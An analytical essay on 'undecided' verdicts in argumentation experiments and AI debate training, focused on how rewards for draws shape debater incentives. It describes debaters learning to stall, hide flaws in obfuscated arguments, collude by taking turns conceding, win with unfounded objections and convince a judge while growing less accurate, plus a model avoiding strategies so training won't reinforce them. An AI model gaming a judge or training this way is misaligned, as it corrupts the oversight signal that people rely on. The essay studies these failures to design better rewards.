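In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) asked 20 people in Dubai to rate conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). In one set, the first argument was that Mary doesn't limit her phone use, so she has a large phone bill. The objection was that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit her phone use. The reply was that she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. Each person judged six sets like this one, with the first argument alone, with the objection added, and with both the objection and the reply.

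In theory, the first argument is *in* on its own, *out* after the objection, and *in* again after the reply. Average confidence moved in the expected directions, from 5.9 to 4.0 and then to 5.2, but the objection only lowered it to the middle of the scale, "as false as true", and the reply did not fully restore it. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection made people think of others.

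A challenger might therefore gain from an objection that fails. If a judge accepts only claims above a certain level of confidence, an objection that the claimant fully answers could still turn an accepted claim into an undecided one. Rahwan and colleagues advise designers of persuasive software to avoid discussion that may reveal an objection, even if the software can answer it.

In a second study with 47 people, some of the problems had the same pattern of attacks as the burglary example, where two incompatible alibis each refute the neighbour's sighting. In one problem, the first argument is that Cody cannot escape by flying because he does not fly. The objection is that Cody is a bird, and the two replies are that he is a rabbit and that he is a cat. The grounded labelling leaves all four arguments undecided, while every preferred labelling accepts the first. People's confidence in the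 first argument recovered about as well with two incompatible replies as with a single reply, which favours the preferred labellings. However, each person saw only one type of problem, so the groups were small and the study could have missed a small difference.

The scale had no "undecided" answer, and its midpoint, 4, is a poor substitute. Someone may choose 4 because the arguments balance or because they have no idea, and an average of 4 can also come from people who disagree.

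The arguments may not have had the intended structure either. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed them to 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers saw the intended one-way attacks as one-way, and most people thought the arguments attacked each other. If Mary's speech disorder and her unlimited phone use attack each other, the grounded labelling leaves the phone bill undecided, and an average of 4.0 is about what the theory would predict.

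### How often people answer "undecided"

In their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume asked 130 students in Luxembourg to judge arguments as accepted, rejected or undecided. Each student judged one set of three to five arguments alone, discussed it in a small group that tried to agree on an answer, and then judged it alone again. *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same experiment in more detail, so the two papers do not provide independent samples.

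Sixty students received sets with the burglary pattern. In one set, a 1972 encyclopedia says that amylase is an enzyme (A), and a 2006 article says that it is not (B). Two studies from 2011 both correct the article, but one calls amylase an active enzyme (C) and the other calls it an inactive one (D). Most students marked C and D undecided, as both the grounded and the preferred labellings predict. But the instructions told them to do this whenever two arguments attack each other, so their answers are weak evidence of what judges would do unprompted.

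Their answers on A and B are more informative because the theories differ on them. As with the burglary, the grounded labelling leaves both undecided, while every preferred labelling accepts A and rejects B.

Another 25 students received a set in which three arguments attack each other in a ring, each of the three attacks B, and B attacks A. The grounded and preferred labellings leave all five undecided, but a less common semantics called CF2 accepts A and rejects B. To apply CF2, one sorts the arguments into the same groups as for the blocking labelling. From the first group, one picks arguments that do not attack each other until no more can be added without conflict. One then deletes every argument in later groups that the chosen arguments attack, and repeats the process in those groups. Any one of the three ring arguments can be picked, and each attacks B, so B is always deleted and nothing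 is left to attack A.

The published percentages correspond to these counts of final answers on A and B:

| Attacks and subject | "Undecided" | Accepted A or rejected B | Accepted B or rejected A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| burglary pattern, science | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| burglary pattern, mathematics | 1 | 39 | 0 | 40 |
| burglary pattern, news | 11 | 27 | 2 | 40 |
| ring of three, science | 6 | 28 | 16 | 50 |

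With the burglary pattern, students chose "undecided" in only 12 of the 120 cases (10%) where the grounded labelling predicts it. With the ring, they chose it in 6 of 50 cases (12%), even though the preferred labellings predict it there too. A judge who thinks like these students would usually give a definite verdict on a claim that holds whichever alibi is true. Wu and Caminada would not accept such a claim in a criminal trial, where people might also be more cautious than the students were about amylase.

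The answers also count against the blocking labelling as a description of how people reason. In both patterns, that labelling accepts B and rejects A. Only 2 of 120 answers matched this for the burglary pattern. For the ring, 16 of 50 did, but Cramer and Guillaume suspect that students distrusted A because it cited an encyclopedia from 1962.

Students sometimes doubted arguments that every semantics accepts. Fifteen of them saw a news report that Donald Trump had shot a lion, an objection to it, and a successful reply to the objection. Six accepted the report, six rejected it and three called it undecided. The students had instructions to ignore what they already knew, but they may have found the story implausible or trusted news reports less than scientific articles.

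Judges also have to notice the attacks. Guillaume and colleagues asked the students to draw them before judging the arguments. Students drew 64% of the intended attacks when working alone and 80% after discussion. CF2 predicted their final answers better from the intended graph (72.4%) than from the graphs they had drawn themselves (63.6%). If a debate system asked a judge for the attacks and computed the labels from them, its verdict might therefore differ from the one the judge would give directly.

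### Doubt in harder disputes

People used "undecided" much more in a later experiment. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019), 61 students judged sets of three to eight arguments about buried treasure on an imaginary island. In one set, Greg says that Hans is not trustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well. Hans says that Irina is not trustworthy and that there is treasure behind the bridge. Each student judged six of the twelve sets, with a drawing of the attacks, and again discussed every set before giving a final answer.

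The table gives the percentage of answers that each semantics predicted correctly in the two experiments. Random answers would score about 33%.

| Answers | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 students, before discussion | 44.4% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| 130 students, after discussion | 49.2% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| treasure island, all 61 students | 75.0% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| treasure island, 27 selected students | 73.1% | 73.7% | 79.8% |

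The grounded labelling did worst in the first experiment but about as well as CF2 in the second. It leaves 48 of the 60 treasure arguments undecided, so someone who always answered "undecided" would agree with it 80% of the time. Cramer and Guillaume found that many students chose "undecided" whenever they saw any reason for doubt. They think more people took this shortcut because the larger sets and the unfamiliar story made the task harder, but they have not tested this explanation.

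To study the others, they first set aside 12 students whose answers often broke basic rules, such as rejecting an argument after accepting its attacker. Of the remaining 49, 22 never departed from the grounded labelling except by breaking those rules. The other 27 departed from it in other ways, and CF2 predicted their answers best. The grounded labelling scored lower in this group partly because the researchers had selected students who departed from it. But CF2 also beat the preferred labellings there, and the selection did not favour one of those two over the other.

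No existing semantics fit all the results. CF2 did worse than competing semantics on a set containing a ring of six arguments, and Cramer and Guillaume called for a variant that handles such rings differently. In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre (2019) propose a new semantics intended to match what people consider a rational judgment, and cite an empirical study to support it.

For AI debate, the shortcut matters more than which semantics fits best. A student could tick "undecided" after tracing every attack or after stopping at the first sign of doubt. If judges take the shortcut too, a losing debater can get an undecided verdict by making the dispute too complicated to follow.

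A single "undecided" answer option also covers several of the statuses that Wu and Caminada distinguish. The experiments record the same answer for a doubtful alibi and for an argument in a ring of three, where each argument attacks the next, although only the alibi could consistently be accepted.

### "Neither" and "don't know"

Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, gave people more ways to express doubt. They recruited 69 people online to judge one or both of two dialogues about flu vaccines, and collected 40 sets of answers for each dialogue. After each of five steps, participants rated every statement on a seven-level scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. They could also answer "don't know", which was separate from the scale.

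Most people used at least four different levels over a dialogue, so the three labels miss distinctions that people make. Participants gave the two neutral answers more often in the second dialogue, which was mainly about whether the children's vaccine contained a mercury-based preservative. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to the specialised subject, because they had asked participants not to look anything up. If that is right, much of this doubt came from participants' lack of knowledge, and a few minutes of research might have removed it.

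"Neither agree nor disagree" suits someone who finds both sides equally convincing, and "don't know" suits someone who cannot judge. Polberg and Hunter treated the two answers as the same value in their analysis, so their figures do not distinguish between these two kinds of participant. Participants did choose between the answers, so reanalysing the original data could show how often they gave each one.

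Participants also disagreed about which statements conflicted. The first dialogue opens with the claim that hospital staff do not need flu shots. The reply is that staff are exposed to the virus a lot, so the shots would be good for them. In about 61% of answers, participants called the reply a reason against the claim, but in 32% they called it a reason for it. One participant agreed with both statements, saying that staff should be free to choose. A judge who sees no conflict will not call the dispute undecided, however strong the arguments are.

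### What judges in debate experiments may answer

Debate experiments have usually given the judge fewer options. Neither Irving and colleagues' image game nor the OpenAI physics debates allowed an undecided verdict.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also makes human judges choose a side, but records how sure they are. One copy of the language model GPT-4o argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false, using the same kind of reference sources, over three rounds in which the judge can ask questions. In a comparison condition, the judge talks to a single copy that argues for an assigned side. Before and after the discussion, the judge answers "true" or "false" and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. A judge who finds the two sides equally convincing must still pick one, and can show doubt only through a low rating.

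A designer could turn such ratings into a third verdict by counting every answer below a cut-off as undecided. This helps only if the ratings track accuracy. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose a judge gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 with 55% confidence:

- If the judge is calibrated, 54 of the first group and 22 of the second are correct, or 76% overall. Treating the second group as undecided leaves 60 verdicts, and 90% of them are correct.
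- If the ratings have nothing to do with accuracy, 76% of each group is correct. Treating the second group as undecided throws away about 30 correct answers, and the remaining verdicts are no more accurate than before.

Calibration alone is not enough, however. If half of all claims are true, a judge who gives every claim a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the claims apart.

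None of these experiments had the same debates judged both with and without an undecided option, so none measures the value of a third verdict. They also don't show how a language model judge would use the option. A model might rarely choose it, or choose it whenever a transcript is long. It might also favour whichever debater speaks first, in which case changing the speaking order could turn a win into a tie.

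### Separating an unsure judge from a balanced dispute

A judge might call a claim about the bridge's steel undecided because two equally reliable laboratories disagree about it. The evidence is then balanced, and a better judge would also call the claim undecided. Or one report might settle the matter, but the judge doesn't know enough metallurgy to follow it. The doubt then comes from the judge, and more time or an explanation could remove it.

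A probability alone does not distinguish a judge who knows little from one who has weighed a lot of evidence on both sides. If we start out thinking every possible bias equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% both for a coin that nobody has tossed and for one that has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the chance rises to 80% for the first coin but only to about 50.1% for the second. Likewise, the judge who knows little should change their mind more easily.

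An experiment could separate the two kinds of doubt as follows:

1. Researchers write each dispute in three versions. In one the evidence establishes the claim, in another it refutes the claim, and in the third it is equally strong on both sides.
2. Judges answer "true", "false" or "undecided". Those who choose "undecided" also say whether the sides were equally strong or they could not assess the arguments.
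3. Some judges, chosen at random, get twice as much time. They work alone, so that they cannot simply adopt a group's opinion.
4. All judges see some of the same disputes again some weeks later, with the debaters in the opposite order.

If the doubt comes from the judges, giving them more time should produce fewer "undecided" answers, and the new answers should mostly be correct. Their answers may also change when they see the same dispute again. If the dispute is balanced, capable judges should keep answering "undecided" regardless of the time limit or order of presentation.

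The Luxembourg experiment gives a rough idea of what extra time might do, although its students were given discussion instead. In the set with the ring of three, "undecided" answers on A and B fell from 11 of 50 before discussion to 6 of 50 afterwards, while answers that agreed with CF2 rose from 20 to 28. Most students still called the arguments in the ring, which directly conflicted, undecided. Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge that some students may only have followed their group. To discourage guessing, the researchers had also told students that every set had one correct response, which may have made "undecided" look like a failure to find it.

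Repeating the judgment is easier with a language model because the model can start afresh each time. Identical verdicts would not prove high confidence, though, because a model set to always select the most probable answer will give the same verdict even when it assigns a probability of 51% to "true" and 49% to "false". Changing the order of the debaters or rewording their arguments would be a better check.

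The researchers would also need to count "undecided" answers in disputes that the evidence settles. Suppose 10 of every 100 disputes are balanced, and a judge answers "undecided" in 80% of the balanced disputes and 20% of the settled ones. The judge will call 8 balanced disputes and 18 settled ones undecided, so 8 of the 26 "undecided" verdicts, or 31%, will be right. An "undecided" verdict from this judge would be a reason to ask for another judge or more evidence, but not to conclude that the dispute is balanced.

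Obfuscated arguments would be the hardest to classify this way. If one of 1,024 steps is wrong and nobody can find it, doubling the time will hardly help. The judges will stay in doubt, as they do in a balanced dispute, even though the argument is unsound. Someone running a real debate, unlike researchers who planted the flaw, would not know that the argument is unsound.

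## What reward should an undecided verdict give?

When a judge is undecided, for whatever reason, the training program still has to give each debater a reward. That reward affects how often undecided verdicts occur, because training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent.

Suppose a win gives a reward of +1 and a loss gives −1. A debater who wins with probability q and otherwise loses has an expected reward of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. If her chance of winning is 20%, her expected reward is −0.6. If she can stall to keep the claim undecided, she does better by stalling whenever an undecided verdict gives more than −0.6. Training will make stalling more common in a language model if its stalling attempts get more reward than its other attempts, even if the model doesn't plan to stall.

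If the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and u for an undecided verdict, a debater whose chance of winning is below (1 + u)/2 does better by stalling than by competing. That threshold is 50% when u is 0 and 25% when u is −0.5. Stalling can be the better choice even if it sometimes fails. Suppose u is 0 and a debater has a 20% chance of winning if she competes, which gives her an expected reward of −0.6. If she stalls instead, succeeding half the time and losing otherwise, her expected reward is −0.5.

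### What stalling pays under each rule

The table shows a debater with a 20% chance of winning against an opponent with an 80% chance. If they argue the point and get a decision, the debater's expected reward is −0.6 and the opponent's is +0.6.

| Rule for an undecided verdict | She gets by stalling | He gets | Is stalling better for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the claimant loses, and she is the challenger | +1 | −1 | yes |
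| the claimant loses, and she is the claimant | −1 | +1 | no |
| zero for both | 0 | 0 | yes |
| a penalty of 0.5 for both | −0.5 | −0.5 | yes |
| a penalty of 0.7 for both | −0.7 | −0.7 | no |
| rerun the debate with the same chances | −0.6 | +0.6 | no difference |
| pay by the judge's probability, which stays at 50% | 0 | 0 | yes |

If the claimant loses undecided claims, even a strong challenger gains by stalling. When a win gives +1 and a loss gives −1, a challenger with a 90% chance of winning expects +0.8 from arguing the point but gets +1 from a successful stall. If an undecided verdict gives both debaters zero, only the one more likely to lose gains by stalling.

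A shared penalty has to be large to deter a weak debater from seeking an undecided verdict. It must exceed 0.6 for a debater with a 20% chance of winning and 0.9 for one with a 5% chance. The honest debater receives the same penalty. Suppose it is 0.7 and the weaker side still leaves the judge in doubt, perhaps with an obfuscated argument. An honest opponent who expected +0.6 then gets −0.7 despite doing nothing to cause the doubt.

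The penalty can also change which claims an honest debater makes. Suppose he can argue either that the bridge is safe, which wins 70% of the time and otherwise ends undecided, or only that no inspector has reported a crack, which wins 80% of the time and loses 20%. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, the narrower claim is worth 0.6 on average. The full claim is worth 0.7 without a penalty, but only 0.49 with a penalty of 0.7 for an undecided verdict. Training then favours the narrower claim, even though the judge never finds the full claim false.

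Penalising only the debater who caused the doubt would be fairer, but the judge would have to know who that was. In the physics debates with obfuscated arguments, long arguments looked much the same whether they were sound or flawed.

A shared penalty also makes the game non-zero-sum, so the debaters can gain by cooperating. Two copies of one model could take turns conceding hard questions. Each would average 0 instead of −0.7, and the verdicts would be clear but unrelated to the arguments. According to the researchers' summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win.

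Discarding undecided debates avoids having to choose a reward for them, but it can hide stalling. Suppose the weaker debater would win 20 of 100 debates and lose 80, but leaves 60 of those 80 undecided by stalling. She then has 20 wins and 20 losses in the decided debates, so the two sides look evenly matched. Discarding also removes the questions that judges find hardest, so the debaters learn nothing from them.

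Rerunning an undecided debate only delays the result if the chances stay the same from run to run. If 60% of debates end undecided, a decision takes 2.5 runs on average. But a debater who can tell when she is losing may stall only then. Suppose she would win 20% of debates and lose 80% without stalling, but can stall half of those losses and force a rerun. She then eventually wins a third of the time. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, stalling raises her expected reward from −0.6 to −0.33. If she could stall every debate she was about to lose, she would eventually win.

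A limit on reruns prevents this, but it requires a separate rule for what reward to give if the last run is also undecided. A claim that nobody can settle, such as how an unrevealed coin landed, will reach the limit every time. If the doubt comes from the judge, showing the same debate to a new judge may help more than running a new debate.

The last option bases the reward on the judge's probability, so undecided verdicts need no separate rule. If the judge thinks the claim has probability p, the claimant gets 2p − 1 and the challenger gets the negative of that. At 60%, the claimant gets +0.2, even if that falls short of the standard of proof. But the weaker debater still gains by keeping the judge from learning anything. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models debates mathematically and includes a strategy of refusing to engage, which immediately ends the debate in its starting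 state. In an AI debate, this would leave the judge with a first impression. If that impression is 50%, the weaker debater gets the same reward as for a draw, and if it already favours the weaker debater, he gets more.

### Comparing each attempt with its group

Many training methods for language models generate several attempts at the same task and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. Attempts above the average become more likely, and attempts below it become less likely. The effect of an undecided verdict therefore depends on the other results in its group. Here are some possible groups of eight attempts by one debater:

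| Results | Undecided pays | Group average | Undecided attempts | Losses | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 8 undecided | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| 6 undecided, 2 losses | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | – |
| 6 undecided, 2 losses | −0.5 | −0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 | – |
| 7 undecided, 1 win | 0 | +0.125 | −0.125 | – | +0.875 |

The last three columns give each reward's distance from the group's average. If all eight attempts are undecided, every distance is zero and the debater learns nothing. A penalty of 0.5 doesn't change this, because it lowers each reward and the average by the same amount. So once a debater stalls on every attempt, the penalty no longer discourages stalling.

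If six attempts are undecided and get a reward of 0, and the other two lose, the undecided ones are 0.25 above average, so training reinforces stalling. A penalty of 0.5 for undecided attempts halves this gap but still leaves them above average. Some training methods also divide each attempt's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The penalty then makes no difference in this group, because it halves the standard deviation too. Undecided attempts fall below average only if the group contains enough wins, as in the last row.

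If her opponent's group has six undecided verdicts and two wins, his average reward is 0.25, so each win is 0.75 above the average and each undecided verdict is 0.25 below it. He learns to bring the debate to a decision, while she learns to prevent one. A reward of zero for an undecided verdict may therefore work well if an honest debater can usually make the matter clear, but it works badly with obfuscated arguments, because the honest debater can't do so.

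Discarding has a different effect here. If the program drops the six undecided attempts and averages the rest, the two losses both equal the average, so nothing is reinforced or discouraged. If it instead compares rewards with a fixed value of 0, the losses discourage competing and the discarded attempts have no effect, which is the same as giving an undecided verdict a reward of 0.

What the attempts in a group have in common also matters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one debater, Alice, solves a mathematics problem and another, Bob, criticises her solution. The program picks one turn at random, generates several versions of it after the same earlier turns, and continues the debate from each version to the end, so it can compare several of Bob's replies to the same solution.

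The judge, a weaker language model, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob gets the rest, so if she wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25. A four-four split gives each of them 0.5, halfway between a win and a loss.

Suppose Bob writes eight replies to a correct solution. Seven win no votes and one wins two of its eight. His average reward is about 0.03, and the reward for that one reply is about 0.22 higher. Training will reinforce the reply even though six of the eight votes went against it. In the experiments, Bob learned to object to ambiguities in the wording of problems, which occasionally got him part of the reward but rarely a majority of the votes. A majority rule would have given him no reward for most of these objections. But it would also have given Alice the same reward for winning five votes as for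 winning all eight.

### When honest opinions hardly move

When the reward depends on the judge's probability, debaters gain from a good argument only if it changes the judge's mind. Demski argued against honest judging in 2020 on the grounds that this may not happen often enough to train the debaters. In his example, which involves summing a long list of numbers, the debaters are supposed to learn to split the list and state the sum of each half.

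Early in training, neither debater is reliable, so the judge has no reason to believe these sums or the opponent's complaints about them. A debater who splits the list earns no more than one who just states a total. Late in training, a judge who has come to trust the first debater may believe it whether or not it answers an objection, so answering earns nothing extra. Any useful signal would have to come from the middle of training, but Demski saw no clear reason to expect one there, particularly on questions that need long debates.

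*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment that trained only Bob, using the known answers to the problems. When Bob was rewarded for saying correctly whether Alice was right, he learned to do so reasonably well. When he was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The paper suggests that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy, or that the judge may have been too reluctant to change its first opinion. Either would weaken the training signal as Demski feared, though this judge was a language model and the task was mathematics.

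Kosoy was less worried about draws. She suggested that the judge give each answer a probability and reward each debater with its answer's probability minus the opponent's. If Alaska gets 45% and Bali 35%, the rewards are +0.1 and −0.1. If both debaters give the same answer, both get 0. Demski objected that such a round has no training signal. Kosoy replied that a learning algorithm should keep looking for something better than 0, since rewards go up to 1. She conceded that debaters who agree have no incentive to find flaws in each other's answers. Her reply also depends on some training attempts giving different answers. If they all give the same one, every reward equals the group's average, which leaves no difference to learn from.

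Shah proposed discarding those rounds and sampling again. Demski answered that sampling a new question means the debaters never learn from questions they agree on, even if they agree on a wrong answer. Sampling new answers to the same question keeps the question in training but may take many tries, because training may soon remove the randomness from the answers. A commenter in the same discussion suggested rewarding varied answers with a bonus that shrinks as training progresses.

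Christiano mentioned another remedy, in which the debaters would return to the main question after a side debate about one claim. A debater who had made an untenable claim would eventually be penalized for it. Catching a lie would then have consequences even if the judge's opinion on the main question hardly changed.

### Paying to continue a line of debate

Barnes and Christiano ran into a form of stalling in their structured debates. If the rules pick at random which debater chooses the next branch, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever she gets to choose. The debate may then never reach a statement that the judge can understand. To prevent this, they made debaters pay a small part of their score for the choice:

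1. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to pay to continue.
2. If neither is willing, the debate ends.
3. If one is willing, that debater pays and chooses where to go next.
4. If both are willing, the rules select one of them at random.

The deduction for each round must be large enough to deter stalling. Suppose a debater expects −0.6 if the debate is decided, but can get 0, before deductions, by stalling. At 0.05 a round, she would lose that advantage after 12 rounds. If the debate is limited to ten, she can stall throughout, finish with −0.5 and still be better off. A deduction of more than 0.06 a round would deter her. But an honest debater who needs ten rounds to establish a true claim may face the same deductions, and at 0.06 a round they would reduce the value of his win from 1 to 0.4.

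These payments work best when the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Suppose a challenger knows that one of 1,024 steps is wrong but not which one, and a payment of 0.05 buys a ruling on one step. Finding the flaw would turn a loss into a win, a gain of 2, but the chance of finding it is 1 in 1,024. The expected gain is about 0.002, which is less than the payment, so she shouldn't pay, and the debate ends sooner with the judge still in doubt.

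### Scoring stated probabilities

Rewarding debaters only for winning also trains them to exaggerate their confidence. In Barnes and Christiano's example, an honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the true answer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probabilities that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their actual belief. Under one such rule, the logarithmic score, a debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the claim being true if it is true, or to it being false if it is false.

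| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false | Expected score at a true probability of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The dishonest debater is slightly ahead in 98% of cases but far behind in the other 2%. If the reward is the difference between the two scores, he expects to lose about 0.086 per claim. This expected loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Barnes and Christiano used this kind of score and trained debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

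The quadratic score, which penalises the squared error, is proper too, but it would put the dishonest debater only about 0.0004 behind. This is a problem for debate because disagreements about single steps are often small. The logarithmic score separates forecasts near certainty better, but a debater who gives 100% to a false claim scores minus infinity, so the program would need to limit the probabilities or the penalty.

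Scoring rules need an outcome, and an undecided claim doesn't have one. The program could use the judge's probability instead, for example by treating a judge at 50% as if the claim were true half the time. But debaters would then do best by predicting the judge's opinion, even when they know more than the judge. If a debater knows that a claim is 98% likely and the judge is stuck at 50%, saying 98% gives an average score of −1.97, while saying 50% gives −0.69.

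### Counting ties and rewarding abstention

Statisticians who rank players or products from pairwise comparisons also have to decide how to count a tie. In the Bradley–Terry model, a competitor with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a + b). Roger Davidson's 1970 extension adds ties by making the probabilities of "a wins", "b wins" and "tie" proportional to a, b and ν√(ab), where ν controls how common ties are. With strengths of 9 and 1 and ν = 2, these weights are 9, 1 and 6, so the stronger competitor wins about 56% of the time, loses about 6% and ties about 38%. Ties are most common between equals, so a tie is evidence that the two are close in strength.

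When one estimates strengths from results with this model, a tie counts as half a win for each side, which corresponds to a reward of 0 on the scale from −1 to +1. That seems reasonable if ties are accidental, but a debater can produce them deliberately. The debater who turned 60 of her 80 losses into undecided verdicts has 20 wins, 20 losses and 60 ties. The model would rate her as equal to an opponent who beats her in four out of five debates when she doesn't stall.

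Playing different versions of the debaters against each other could show which debater causes undecided verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* paired each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, because the win rate between current versions can stay steady while both improve. The same method could track undecided verdicts. If later versions of the challenger produce more of them against every version of the claimant, the challenger is probably learning to stall.

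Research on false statements by language models deals with a simpler case, in which a single model may answer or say it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing, and that graders should deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and abstaining earns 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w), which is 50% when w is 1 and 90% when w is 9. *TruthRL* (2025) trains models with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, which sets the threshold at 50%.

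These methods don't transfer directly to undecided verdicts. They rely on graders who know the right answers, and a model that abstains affects only its own score, while a debater who stalls denies her opponent a win. Conceding is the closest equivalent to abstaining in a debate. Suppose a win gives +1 and a loss −1, but a debater who concedes gets −0.5 and her opponent gets +0.5. She does better by conceding than by competing if her chance of winning is below 25%. But if an undecided verdict gives her 0 and she can reliably get one, she will stall instead. Reducing the penalty for conceding therefore works only if she gets a higher reward from conceding than from stalling, so a designer has to set the two rewards together.

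Without a reward for conceding, an instruction to concede has little lasting effect. Under one version of Bob's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, his first duty was to the truth and he was supposed to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because his reward was the share of votes that Alice didn't get. A second version, which required him to present the strongest evidence against Alice's solution, led to the same behaviour.

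### Results from debate training

For several years, most experiments on AI debate tested how well judges did when existing models debated, without training the debaters on the verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain in judges' accuracy from training the debaters, after an earlier attempt found none. The debaters in the 2024 paper argued for assigned answers to questions with two options, so each debate had a winner.

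*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, lets the first debater, Alice, choose her own answer. It compares three ways of training on the same mathematics problems. In the first, the judge evaluates Alice's solutions without hearing from Bob. In the second, Bob criticises the solutions before the judge evaluates them. In the third, a program checks Alice's answers against the known ones, which gives a rough upper limit for the other two.

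| Training reward | Runs | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| judge after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also held up better later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the rewards kept rising, which means Alice was getting better at convincing the judge but worse at mathematics. However, in preliminary runs with no word limit for Bob, he soon won almost every debate, so the researchers limited his criticism to between 50 and 150 words. They acknowledge that this limit can also keep him from explaining a subtle error.

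The same work contains the most direct evidence on draws, in a single sentence. Preliminary debate runs that permitted draws, or used a critic that did not learn, did about as well as the judge alone or worse. The researchers conclude that it is essential to train Bob together with Alice. That could explain the results with a fixed critic, but it doesn't obviously explain the results with draws. The sentence doesn't give the reward for a draw or the share of debates that ended in one, so the poor results could come from stalling, a weaker training signal or something else. They are a reason to be cautious about draws, but they don't show that every reward for a draw fails.

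It is unclear whether the critic even needs to be trained. Gould and colleagues (2026), as summarised by the Google DeepMind researchers, imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping the best. They found that criticism improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic as well added little.

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues reported on a similar mathematics experiment. According to the same summary, the solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with unfounded objections. Both can happen if training compares attempts within a group. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, then on the scale from −1 to +1 a correct solution earns −0.8 on average and an incorrect one −0.96. Training would still favour correct solutions because they earn more on average, even though the judge rejects most of them. This may not be what happened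 in the experiment, but it shows that rising accuracy doesn't prove the verdicts are sound.

Prover-estimator debate pays the prover according to the estimator's errors, so it needs no separate payment for doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that the prover's average payoff can be used to check whether training has succeeded, because it falls below a known threshold if the prover can't support its claims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou run what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models and reinforcement learning, using reasoning tasks that are based on long texts and have checkable answers. They designed the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions, but still describe their work as a study of misaligned incentives.

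A system can treat doubt differently in use than in training. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant trained through debate is safe. They expect the protocol to return no answer when an argument is not stable enough. The user can therefore see "no answer" even if training rewarded the debaters by vote share.

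Vote share is the best-tested of these rewards, since it produced a clear gain over a judge working alone. None of these studies reports a comparison of rewards for undecided verdicts with everything else held constant. Researchers could run one using both problems with known answers and problems that the available evidence cannot settle. They would train the same debaters with each reward and count how often the judge was undecided on the problems with known answers. A high count would suggest stalling, though it could also mean that the problems were too hard for the judge.

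Buhl and colleagues worry that a model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. To check for this, they suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. The same check could help tell whether claims end undecided because the problems are too hard or because a debater is stalling. Here, the frozen debater would be the one whose claims keep ending undecided. If its opponent then learns to get correct decisions from the same judge, the problems were not too hard, and the stalling had worked only because the opponent was not yet good enough to stop it.
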